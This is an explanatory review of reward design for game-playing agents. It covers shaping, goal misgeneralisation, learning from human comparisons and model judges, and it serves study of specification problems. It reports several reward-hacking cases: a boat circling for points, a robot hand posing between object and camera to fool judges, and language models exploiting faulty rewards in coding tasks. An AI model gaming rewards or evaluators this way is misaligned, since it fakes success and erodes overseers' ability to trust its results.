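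The suite is less varied than its size suggests. Fan and colleagues produced the programmatic tasks from templates by changing details such as the terrain, starting equipment or required quantity. An average over all of them would give the most weight to the templates with the most variations. *MCU* (2023) also criticises the list of creative tasks, because many repeat each other and a large number are impossible even for people. One task is to build a life-sized replica of "your house", which an agent doesn't have.

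A high success rate on the programmatic half is good evidence that an agent can gather, craft and fight. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could build something a person would like, because Fan and colleagues limited that half to tasks a program could check.

### Why a fair measure can be a poor reward

The measures above can be reasonable for comparing agents but work badly as rewards for training them. Among agents that have never trained on Factorio's production score, a higher score usually comes from a better factory. Training on the score would reinforce anything that raises it, including making chests by hand if the agent discovers that first. Hopkins and colleagues saw no direct reward hacking, but they hadn't trained any agents on the score, and some agents did occasionally trigger a reset of the game. They warn future developers to watch for reward hacking.

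The Crafter score would have a different effect. The gain from a small improvement on achievement $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1+S}{N(1+s_i)}$$

The gain shrinks as $s_i$ grows, so going from 0% to 1% on one achievement raises the score about 36 times as much as going from 50% to 51%. An agent trained to maximise this score would have a strong incentive to try every achievement but little to become reliable at any of them. That suits a test of exploration, but not an agent that people rely on to fetch wood. Crafter's training reward has nearly the opposite bias, and Hafner warns that an agent with limited capacity may collect it by mastering the easy achievements and ignoring the hard ones, which barely raises its score.

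A perfectly accurate measure of success can also be almost useless for training an agent. When Fan and colleagues rewarded an agent only for milking a cow, it succeeded in 0.0% of test episodes. With a hand-written reward that also gave credit for intermediate progress, it succeeded in 62.8% on average, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* changes the diamond reward for the same reason. The standard version rewards only the first log, although the agent needs several. The altered version rewards each log until the agent has enough, while the goal remains a diamond. Because the training reward and the goal are now separate, the researchers can compare them. If the agent collects more reward for logs but gets no closer to a diamond, it has learned the wrong thing from the new reward.

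## What goes wrong when designers write the reward by hand?

Sparse rewards are hard to learn from, so designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, as Fan and colleagues did for their cow-milking agent in Minecraft. This practice, known as reward shaping, risks teaching the agent to collect the extra rewards instead of finishing the task.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest. Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a paper of the same name.

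### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

Suppose an agent has to carry an item to a goal, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. Reaching the goal earns 10, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each pick-up. The agent can drop the item and pick it up again, so it can collect the bonus every two steps. Counting from the first pick-up, with the goal ten steps away, the returns are

$$\text{Loop: } 1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26 \qquad \text{Goal: } 1 + 0.9^{10} \times 10 \approx 4.49$$

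The agent earns more reward by picking up and dropping the item forever than by reaching the goal. Halving the bonus would solve the problem here, but looping would again earn more if the goal were twenty steps away.

The paper behind Klassen's lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), gives a form of bonus that is safe at any size. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The agent earns a bonus when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays it back when it returns. The simplest version would be $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. But the repayment comes later than the bonus, so discounting makes it count for less, and each loop still brings a small profit. Multiplying the new state's potential by $\gamma$ removes this profit:

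$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this works, add up the discounted bonuses along a path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel. The first potential is the same whatever the agent does. In a game that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. In a game that ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

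In the example, let $\Phi = 1$ while the agent holds the item and 0 otherwise. Picking it up earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$. Dropping it earns $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$, which is discounted to $-0.9$ because it comes one step later. The two sum to zero, so looping earns nothing, while going to the goal returns 3.49, the same as without the bonus. If the designer forgot to set the final potential to zero, an agent that could finish with or without the item would get about 0.31 more for finishing with it, even though the original reward didn't favor doing so.

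Although shaping of this kind adds nothing to the total, it changes when the agent gets feedback. The agent earns 0.9 on its first pick-up, perhaps long before it first reaches the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora for simple learners that store their estimates in a table. For these learners, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting with $\Phi(s)$ as the estimate of each state's value. A good potential is therefore a good guess at how much the agent can still earn. In one of Klassen's examples, each move on a grid gives a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A poor guess leaves the best policy unchanged, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping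 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the choice of potential affects how quickly the agent learns.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every game. A designer who knows a particular game may still be able to use one safely. For example, the diamond task's extra reward for logs stops once the agent has enough, so the agent can't keep earning it by repeating the same actions forever.

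### The boat and the coin

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players score by hitting targets along the course, not by progressing around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more than human players on average.

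This is reward hacking because the agent did well on the reward as written but failed at what the researchers wanted. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based. But the score was also the agent's main reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which strategy is best under the main reward, so adding it to this score would have left circling as the better strategy. The researchers would have had to reward finishing the race, and could then have used progress along the course as the potential.

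Sometimes the fault is in the game rather than the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes this distinction but says the boundary is fuzzy. If the boat had slipped through a gap in the scenery and crossed the finish line early, the designers could have kept a reward for finishing but would have needed to close the gap.

In CoinRun, agents learned the wrong behavior even though neither the reward nor the game was at fault. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

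During training, running right and going for the coin earned the same reward, so the agent couldn't learn from the reward which one mattered. Running right was apparently easier to learn. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct reward learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

The reward an agent earns while it misbehaves shows which of these problems it has. The boat earned a lot by circling, so more training on the same score would have reinforced that behavior. The CoinRun agent earned nothing when it ran past the coin, so its reward already counted this as a failure, but it had never met such a case in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level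 was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze where it earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Nobody had added a bonus for keys, so agents can learn to pursue an intermediate step even without reward shaping.

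In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward didn't specify which.

### How experts design rewards

Even experts make mistakes when they write rewards for simple games. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then asked 30 experts to train an agent for a small game called Hungry Thirsty.

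The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be fed for as many of them as possible. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it becomes hungry again on any step when it doesn't eat. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A correct reward is easy to write, with 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise, but many algorithms learn faster when the reward also encourages drinking.

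More than half of the experts (53%) wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. They tended to use each number to rate how good a situation was, but the agent maximises the total over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. If the food is six steps from the water, the best policy is never to eat, because an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns roughly 0.35 per step, while one that travels between the two earns roughly 0.2.

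In addition, 68% of the experts overfitted their reward, which means it worked with the algorithm and settings they had chosen, but another reward would have worked better across a wider range. To see how much this matters, Booth and colleagues compared thousands of rewards while changing the learning algorithm or one of its settings, such as the discount factor. Some rewards that did well in one set-up did badly in another, and the rewards' rankings were largely uncorrelated between set-ups.

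When a team develops a reward while testing one algorithm, it is hard to compare that algorithm fairly with others. Another algorithm may do worse simply because the reward doesn't suit it. A reward that has worked well in a game may also need redesigning when the agent's learning method changes.

### Turning racing etiquette into penalties

Hand-written rewards can succeed even when the rules are vague. Sony's agent Gran Turismo Sophy races cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo, where drivers have to respect racing etiquette. Scimex's *A robot can race faster than the world's best in Gran Turismo* describes this etiquette as loose rules that human judges enforce.

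Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, rewarded their racing agent, Sophy, for progress around the course and for overtaking. They subtracted points for leaving the track, hitting a wall or colliding with another car, with an extra penalty for running into a car from behind. If the collision penalty is too small, the agent gains by forcing its way past other cars, and if it is too large, the agent may stay behind a slower car to avoid any risk of contact.

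To get this right, the developers not only set penalties but also trained Sophy in a mixture of racing situations and tested it against top human drivers. The Decoder dates these races to July and October 2021. Sophy was faster than the drivers in the July time trials but lost the team race. The developers then revised its training, including some of the rewards, and Sophy won the rematch. It won head-to-head races in three combinations of car and track.

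Sophy shows that designers can put an unwritten standard into numbers if they know the activity well and can have people judge the result. But its penalties depend on details of car racing, and somebody designing an agent for another game would have to start again. One referee, in the journal's *Peer Review File*, wasn't convinced that the result was general enough for *Nature*.

### Goals that no reward can express

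Some goals can't be expressed as a Markov reward, the kind reinforcement learning normally assumes, however carefully the designer works. A Markov reward depends only on what happens in the current step. Suppose a game has two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button. The player presses one button in each room and should press the same colour both times. The state records only which room the player is in.

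Let $r_1(R)$ be the reward for pressing red in the first room, and so on. Then, for any choice of numbers,

$$[r_1(R) + r_2(R)] + [r_1(B) + r_2(B)] = [r_1(R) + r_2(B)] + [r_1(B) + r_2(R)]$$

The left side is the total return from the two correct ways to play, and the right side is the total from the two wrong ways. Because the totals are equal, the correct ways can't both earn more than both wrong ways. Discounting the second room's rewards doesn't help, because it affects both sides equally. The designer can solve the problem by adding the colour of the first button to the state.

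Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied goals given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of recorded sequences of play. For each type, they found goals that no Markov reward can express. They also provide efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a given goal or determine that none exists.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses an example in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. They earn the same return under every reward, so no reward can favour the one that would do the right thing in that state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines other difficult cases, including goals that involve attitudes to risk or several objectives.

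### Why safe proxies are so rare

Even when a reward can express the goal, the designer may have to use a proxy, such as the targets in CoastRunners. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected return on the proxy can never decrease the expected return on the true reward, which is a much stricter condition than it sounds.

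Suppose an agent in Minecraft can divide its time between building, farming and standing still.

| How the agent spends its time | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always building | 3 | 3 |
| Always farming | 2 | 1 |
| Always standing still | 0 | 0 |
| Half building, half standing still | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy is hackable even though it ranks the three activities correctly, because an agent that switches from farming to the half-and-half policy raises its proxy reward from 1 to 1.5 while its true reward falls from 2 to 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases where one of the rewards is constant.

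If the agent could only pick one activity and stick to it, the proxy in the table would be safe. More generally, with some exceptions, a useful unhackable proxy exists when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the original result by adding these exceptions, such as a list made up only of mixtures of the same two policies. The result doesn't apply to most learning agents, because they can adjust the probabilities of their actions by any small amount and so aren't limited to a finite list.

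The definition behind this result counts any loss of true reward, even a tiny one on the way to a good policy, so the result doesn't mean that almost every proxy leads to disaster. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a definition closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. By this standard, the Minecraft proxy isn't hackable, because the agent that maximises it always builds, which is also best under the true reward. The CoastRunners score is still hackable if the base policy is that of a human player who finishes the race.

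### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent could also allow for the possibility that its reward is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward $\tilde r$ as evidence about the true reward $r^*$. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind:

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r^*)\, P(r^*), \qquad P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi_{\tilde r},\, r^*)}$$

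Here $J(\pi_{\tilde r}, r^*)$ is the true return of an agent that follows the written reward in that environment, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward.

Suppose a designer who has only seen maps with grass and dirt writes a reward that favours short routes. The agent then meets lava, which the reward doesn't mention. An ordinary agent follows the reward as written and walks across. An agent using inverse reward design accounts for the fact that the designer would have written the same reward whether she considered lava harmless or disastrous. If it plans for the worse possibility, it goes around. The 2021 review *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method reduced reward hacking in experiments and makes agents cautious in unfamiliar situations.

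Booth and colleagues think their results support this approach, because the experts' rewards were often imperfect evidence of what the experts wanted. But many of those rewards also failed in the environment they were designed for, which inverse reward design assumes is unlikely. The CoastRunners score also failed on the course where the agent trained. Caution can also hurt performance in an exploration game, where an unfamiliar object may be exactly what the player needs. Several possible true rewards usually fit the same evidence, a problem that also arises when inferring a goal from how somebody plays.

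### Rewards written by language models

Writing and revising rewards by hand is slow, so researchers have started using language models to do it. *Eureka* (Ma et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the environment's code, and had it write a batch of reward functions. The system trains an agent with each one and measures the result with a separate fitness function, $F$. It then sends GPT-4 the best reward and a summary of how training went, to use in writing the next batch. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka reached the level of human experts in 83% of 29 environments, including one where a robot hand spins a pen, but each round required full training runs.

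*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) shows that Eureka wastes some effort because it often writes the same reward several times under different names, such as "velocity_reward" and "forward_velocity_reward". *RF-Agent* (2026) instead searches for a better reward using a tree of candidates.

Eureka's summaries also leave out most of what the agent did. As *RDA* (2026) points out, they give only the mean, minimum and maximum of each part of the reward. For the boat in CoastRunners, such a summary would show a high score for hitting targets, but not that the boat was going in circles. In RDA, a model that can interpret images examines the agent's behaviour, works out why it failed and checks which parts of the task it completed. This should make behaviour like the boat's easier to catch, provided the task description says the boat is supposed to finish the race.

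Rewards written by language models can still be wrong. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies how these rewards misrepresent a task and proposes simple checks during training to catch the errors. Language models also exploit faulty rewards during their own training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several cases from coding tasks, where one response has been to fix the reward and the environment each time a new exploit appears.

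A more basic problem is that Eureka needs somebody to supply $F$. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because the system can improve a reward but can't decide what good performance is. An earlier system, Text2Reward, lets a person describe what went wrong so that the model can revise its code (*Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks*, 2025). A language model can therefore usefully work out the intermediate rewards for a Minecraft diamond, but for a scenic picture of a waterfall, somebody would still have to judge the results.

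## Can human or model judgement replace a score?

People can often judge a result that they can't define, such as a scenic picture of a waterfall. But a learning agent may need thousands of hours of play, so a person can't judge every step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of an agent's play and trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict their judgements of the rest. The agent used these predictions as its reward.

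### From comparisons to a reward

The agent begins by acting at random, and software cuts its play into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two of them. She picks the better clip, marks them as equally good, or says she can't compare them, in which case the software discards the pair. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much harder to score single clips consistently.

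The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If the numbers for the two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the method assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With totals of 3 and 2, this probability is about 0.73. Training then adjusts the reward model to make people's actual answers more probable, by reducing

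$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\text{first preferred}) + \mu_2 \log P(\text{second preferred})\right]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if she chose the second, and 0.5 if she called them equal. $\mu_2$ is $1 - \mu_1$. In the example, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if she chose the first clip and 1.31 if she chose the second, so an unexpected answer changes the reward model more.

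Only the difference between the totals matters. Totals of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies. The researchers rescale the predictions to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent uses them.

When the totals are far apart, the formula gives a probability close to 1, so a single careless answer could distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the probability at 0.95 and lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71.

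The agent trains on the predicted reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. As it improves, it produces new kinds of clips. People compare some of them, and the reward model learns from their answers. Christiano and colleagues note that this is a limited kind of assistance game, in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

The formula also treats all the judges as if they had one goal. Suppose half of them strongly prefer a stone house and half strongly prefer a wooden one. The reward model will learn to give both houses the same total, which matches none of the judges' preferences.

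### What comparisons achieved in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari games, hiding the score from the agent and using it only to check the results. For each game, contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task compared 5,500 pairs of short clips, taking three to five seconds on each pair. The agents learned a good deal in most of the games, but they often did worse than agents trained on the real score. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

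In the racing game Enduro, the same learning method did better with human judgement than with the score. An agent that acts at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which amounted to shaping the reward.

The method could also teach behaviour that no score covered. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. An agent in Enduro learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons. The researchers, who knew exactly what behaviour they wanted, made these comparisons themselves.

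Comparisons are much less useful when none of the agent's behaviour is good. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is hard to explore, an agent trained only on comparisons made no progress. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by first training agents to imitate recordings of an expert. Adding about 1,000 comparisons then made them better than agents trained only by imitation in seven of nine games. In Pong and Enduro, they reached superhuman scores, which imitation alone couldn't have achieved.

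Most of those comparisons came from a program that read the hidden score. When Ibarz and colleagues used people instead, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People tried to encourage the agent by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this left it repeating behaviour that led nowhere, like the bicycle that circled its starting point.

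In Montezuma's Revenge, human judges also marked the agent down for dying, although dying doesn't lower the game's score. The experiment counts this as an error because it measures success by the score. In a game with an implicit objective, the judges' dislike of dying could be part of the goal.

### Four Minecraft tasks without a score

Atari games can test whether a reward model recovers a known score, but not whether the method works when no score exists. BASALT, the Minecraft competition that Shah and colleagues proposed in 2021, has four tasks with no score. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the instructions for the 2022 competition, summarised below.

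| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Look for a cave and end the attempt inside it, without digging down from the surface. | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | Build a "beautiful waterfall", then move to a good spot and take a "scenic picture" of it. | 5 minutes |
| Pen animals | Build a pen with a gate next to a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village. | 5 minutes |
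| Build a village house | Build a house in the style of the village and in a suitable place, without harming the village, then give a brief tour. | 12 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so in 2021 the agent took its picture by throwing a snowball, and in 2022 by ending the attempt.

A program could count the animals in a pen, but the rest of that task is harder to check, because harming the village includes taking animals from existing pens, damaging farms and attacking villagers. The house-building task is harder still, because the organisers preferred slight differences in the same style to an exact copy of a neighbouring house.

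Entrants could train on recordings of people doing the tasks. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which documents the competition's data, lists 13,928 videos totalling 361 hours, although the report on the 2022 competition gives over 600 hours. Players succeeded in about 95% of attempts, if success means ending the attempt themselves instead of dying or running out of time. This measure misclassifies some attempts. One player finished a waterfall and then stared at it for three minutes until time ran out, and another ended a cave attempt within two seconds, probably by accident.

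To rank the entries, the organisers ran every agent in the same set of worlds. A judge then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and decided which had done better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these decisions into a rating $x$ for each agent, much as Elo ratings summarise chess results. To combine the four tasks, the organisers converted each rating to

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

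where $\mu$ is the average rating on that task and $\sigma$ is the spread of the ratings. The lower limit of 1 stops tiny differences from counting for much when all the agents behave alike. A score of zero means only that an agent was average for its group, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

### How the winners did it

The three best teams of 2021 used very different methods. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), written by the organisers, reports that these teams finished well ahead of the others but so close together that a second round of judging might have changed their order.

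The winner, KAIROS, combined learning with engineering. It trained one network to recognise things like caves and water, and another to move around as people do. A hand-written controller switched between these networks and scripts. In the cave task, a script ended the attempt once the first network detected with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave. The second team, Obsidian, learned only from the recordings.

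The third team, NotYourRL, based its entry on Ibarz and colleagues' method but ran short of time to collect human comparisons, so it labelled clips by rule. It ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model learned to predict these labels with over 80% accuracy, but training the agent on it brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of the final entry. A network might distinguish people from agents by how smoothly they move, without learning anything about waterfalls, so high accuracy on easy comparisons is weak evidence that a reward model has captured the goal.

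Sixty-three teams took part in 2022. They could start from VPT, a network OpenAI had trained to imitate Minecraft players. Milani and colleagues include two expert players in their results.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
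| UniTeam (2nd place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp's members noticed that in every task the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. They labelled thousands of images by hand to train networks that recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts did most of the rest, including building the house from fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors. This was an effective way to win, but the members themselves had worked out what a house needs and put it into code, so a fifth task would have required new code.

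UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the moment most similar to its own situation and copied what the person did next. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if the two situations diverged.

KAIROS and KABasalt tried to learn a reward model from comparisons, as the organisers had hoped teams would, and both scored slightly below the organisers' baseline. The differences are too small to show that the reward models lowered the scores. The competition also allowed finalists only four days of training and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. Still, BASALT gives little evidence that comparisons can teach an agent to build a house. Its best results came from imitation and from engineers who coded their own understanding of the tasks into the software.

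### What 3,000 judgements contain

The comparisons from 2022 are also useful as data. *BEDD*, by Milani and colleagues, describes a dataset of 3,049 judgements of 17 agents by 65 paid workers. The agents are the top 13 entries, the behavioural cloning baseline, a random agent and the two human experts. Judges chose the better video, gave a written reason and answered several narrower questions, such as which player seemed more human or did less harm to the village.

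GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as the human experts, but the judges thought much less of the locations it chose and the pictures it took. A program that checked only for running water would have missed this difference and rated GoUp nearly as good as a person.

A single narrow question can be misleading too. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do badly on everything except avoiding harm, since an agent that achieves nothing is unlikely to damage a village. A designer who rewarded each quality separately would need to ensure that an agent couldn't collect most of the reward by doing nothing.

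Judges often couldn't choose between two agents. In 2022 they declared a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave, 31% for the waterfall, and 44% each for the pen and the house. The rate in 2021 was 80%. Better agents may have made the choice easier, but the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to a larger pool of online workers and begun asking for written reasons. Shah and colleagues had accepted from the start that judges might give too much weight to unimportant features, but didn't consider this a major problem for a contest, where entrants should be trying to satisfy the judges anyway.

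Time is the main obstacle to using such judgements for training. A worker took about five minutes to compare two Minecraft videos and answer the questions. At that rate, the 5,500 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for one Atari game would take about 470 hours. Shorter clips would be quicker to judge, but a two-second clip of somebody placing a block shows little about whether the house will match the village.

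### Models that judge the play

Fan and colleagues tried to avoid this cost with MineCLIP, the model that judged creative tasks in MineDojo. They trained it on Minecraft videos from YouTube and the words that went with them. MineCLIP turns a short video into one list of numbers, $v$, and a sentence into another, $g$, and measures how well they match by

$$\text{similarity}(v, g) = \frac{v \cdot g}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert}$$

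The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. An agent trained on this number for the sentence "milk a cow" gets more reward when its screen looks like videos in which people talk about milking cows, whether or not it has milked one.

Motif, which Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the language model Llama 2 as the judge in NetHack, a dungeon game that describes events in short text messages. Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages, and the researchers fitted a reward model to its choices, much as Christiano and colleagues had done with people's choices. An agent trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. Llama 2's training data presumably included enough about such games for it to favour messages about finding a staircase, but it wouldn't include one player's private plan for a house.

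Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) uses a model for even more of the work. It is an agent built on the company's Gemini model that plays commercial 3D games. After it learns from human demonstrations, Gemini sets it practice tasks and scores its attempts, which the developers then use for further training. This needs far less human effort, but if Gemini misunderstands what a task requires, the same misunderstanding could affect the task, the attempt and the score.

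Researchers can measure whether such judges agree with people. In *MCU*, GPT-4o writes criteria for a Minecraft task, then looks at one in every 30 frames of a video and scores the play on six qualities, including progress, efficiency and creativity. Twenty expert players also judged such videos. The table shows how accurately two automatic judges predicted which of two videos the experts preferred, measured by F1 score on a scale from 0 to 100.

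| Judge | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o with criteria | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o did much better overall but was no better at mining, and it had trouble with crafting, where success can depend on small details on the screen. It also cost about one-eighth as much as the human judges and was nearly five times faster.

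The paper's headline figure of 91.5% agreement is an average of F1 scores across the six qualities. It covers only the 236 pairs in which the experts had a clear favourite, and excludes ties and pairs in which both videos were bad. Judges in BASALT declared a draw in more than a quarter of comparisons, so these scores don't show how GPT-4o would handle a large share of real cases.

GPT-4o's scores for single videos matched the experts' scores almost as closely as the experts' scores matched each other. For progress, the correlation was 0.78 between GPT-4o and the experts, compared with 0.83 between experts. For creativity, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.69, and some of the disagreement may be a difference in taste.

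Some of the scores for partial progress are harder to interpret. On the waterfall task, GPT-4o gave an average of 0.25 out of 1 to a version of VPT that receives no instructions. Two agents that did receive instructions got 0.15 and 0.05. All the scores are low, but they suggest that an agent can earn some credit without trying to make a waterfall.

Newer models may be better judges, but their agreement with humans needs to be measured again for each model and task. In a robotics test in *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 video clips as successes or failures, using 32 frames from each. It matched the human verdict on 78 clips, whereas guessing would have matched about 50.

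### Agents that learn to please the judge

A judge that ranks existing agents well can still be a poor source of reward, because training also reinforces the judge's mistakes. A fair measure of success can be a poor source of reward too.

When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model in Pong sometimes learned that losing points is bad but not that scoring them is good, and the agent played endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of stopping feedback more directly by freezing reward models from successful runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed. The new agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and there was no further human feedback to correct it.

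An agent can also exploit the judge's point of view. DeepMind's 2020 article on faulty rewards describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it seemed to the person judging the video to have succeeded. The same problem can arise with a Minecraft house if the judge sees only the front. The tour in BASALT's house task helps because the agent has to turn slowly enough to show every wall and the roof. A model that looks at one frame in 30 can also miss a brief event, such as an attack on a villager.

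The remedy with the best evidence in games is to keep asking people to compare clips while the agent learns. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When people or the score-reading program kept comparing new clips, an exploit could still lower performance for a while, but the new labels eventually corrected it. This depends on the judge being able to see what is wrong. In a two-second clip, the boat that circled in CoastRunners might look like it was skilfully hitting its targets.

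Several reward models can also check each other. Christiano and colleagues trained several and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This made learning worse in some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than picking clips at random. Averaging may help more when the judges are large models. In *VisTW* (2025), which tests chatbots on questions about images, the average score from several models matched human scores better than any single model did, with a correlation of about 0.85. But the correlation was nearly identical when the judges saw only the question and a correct answer, without the image, so high agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge has looked at the evidence.

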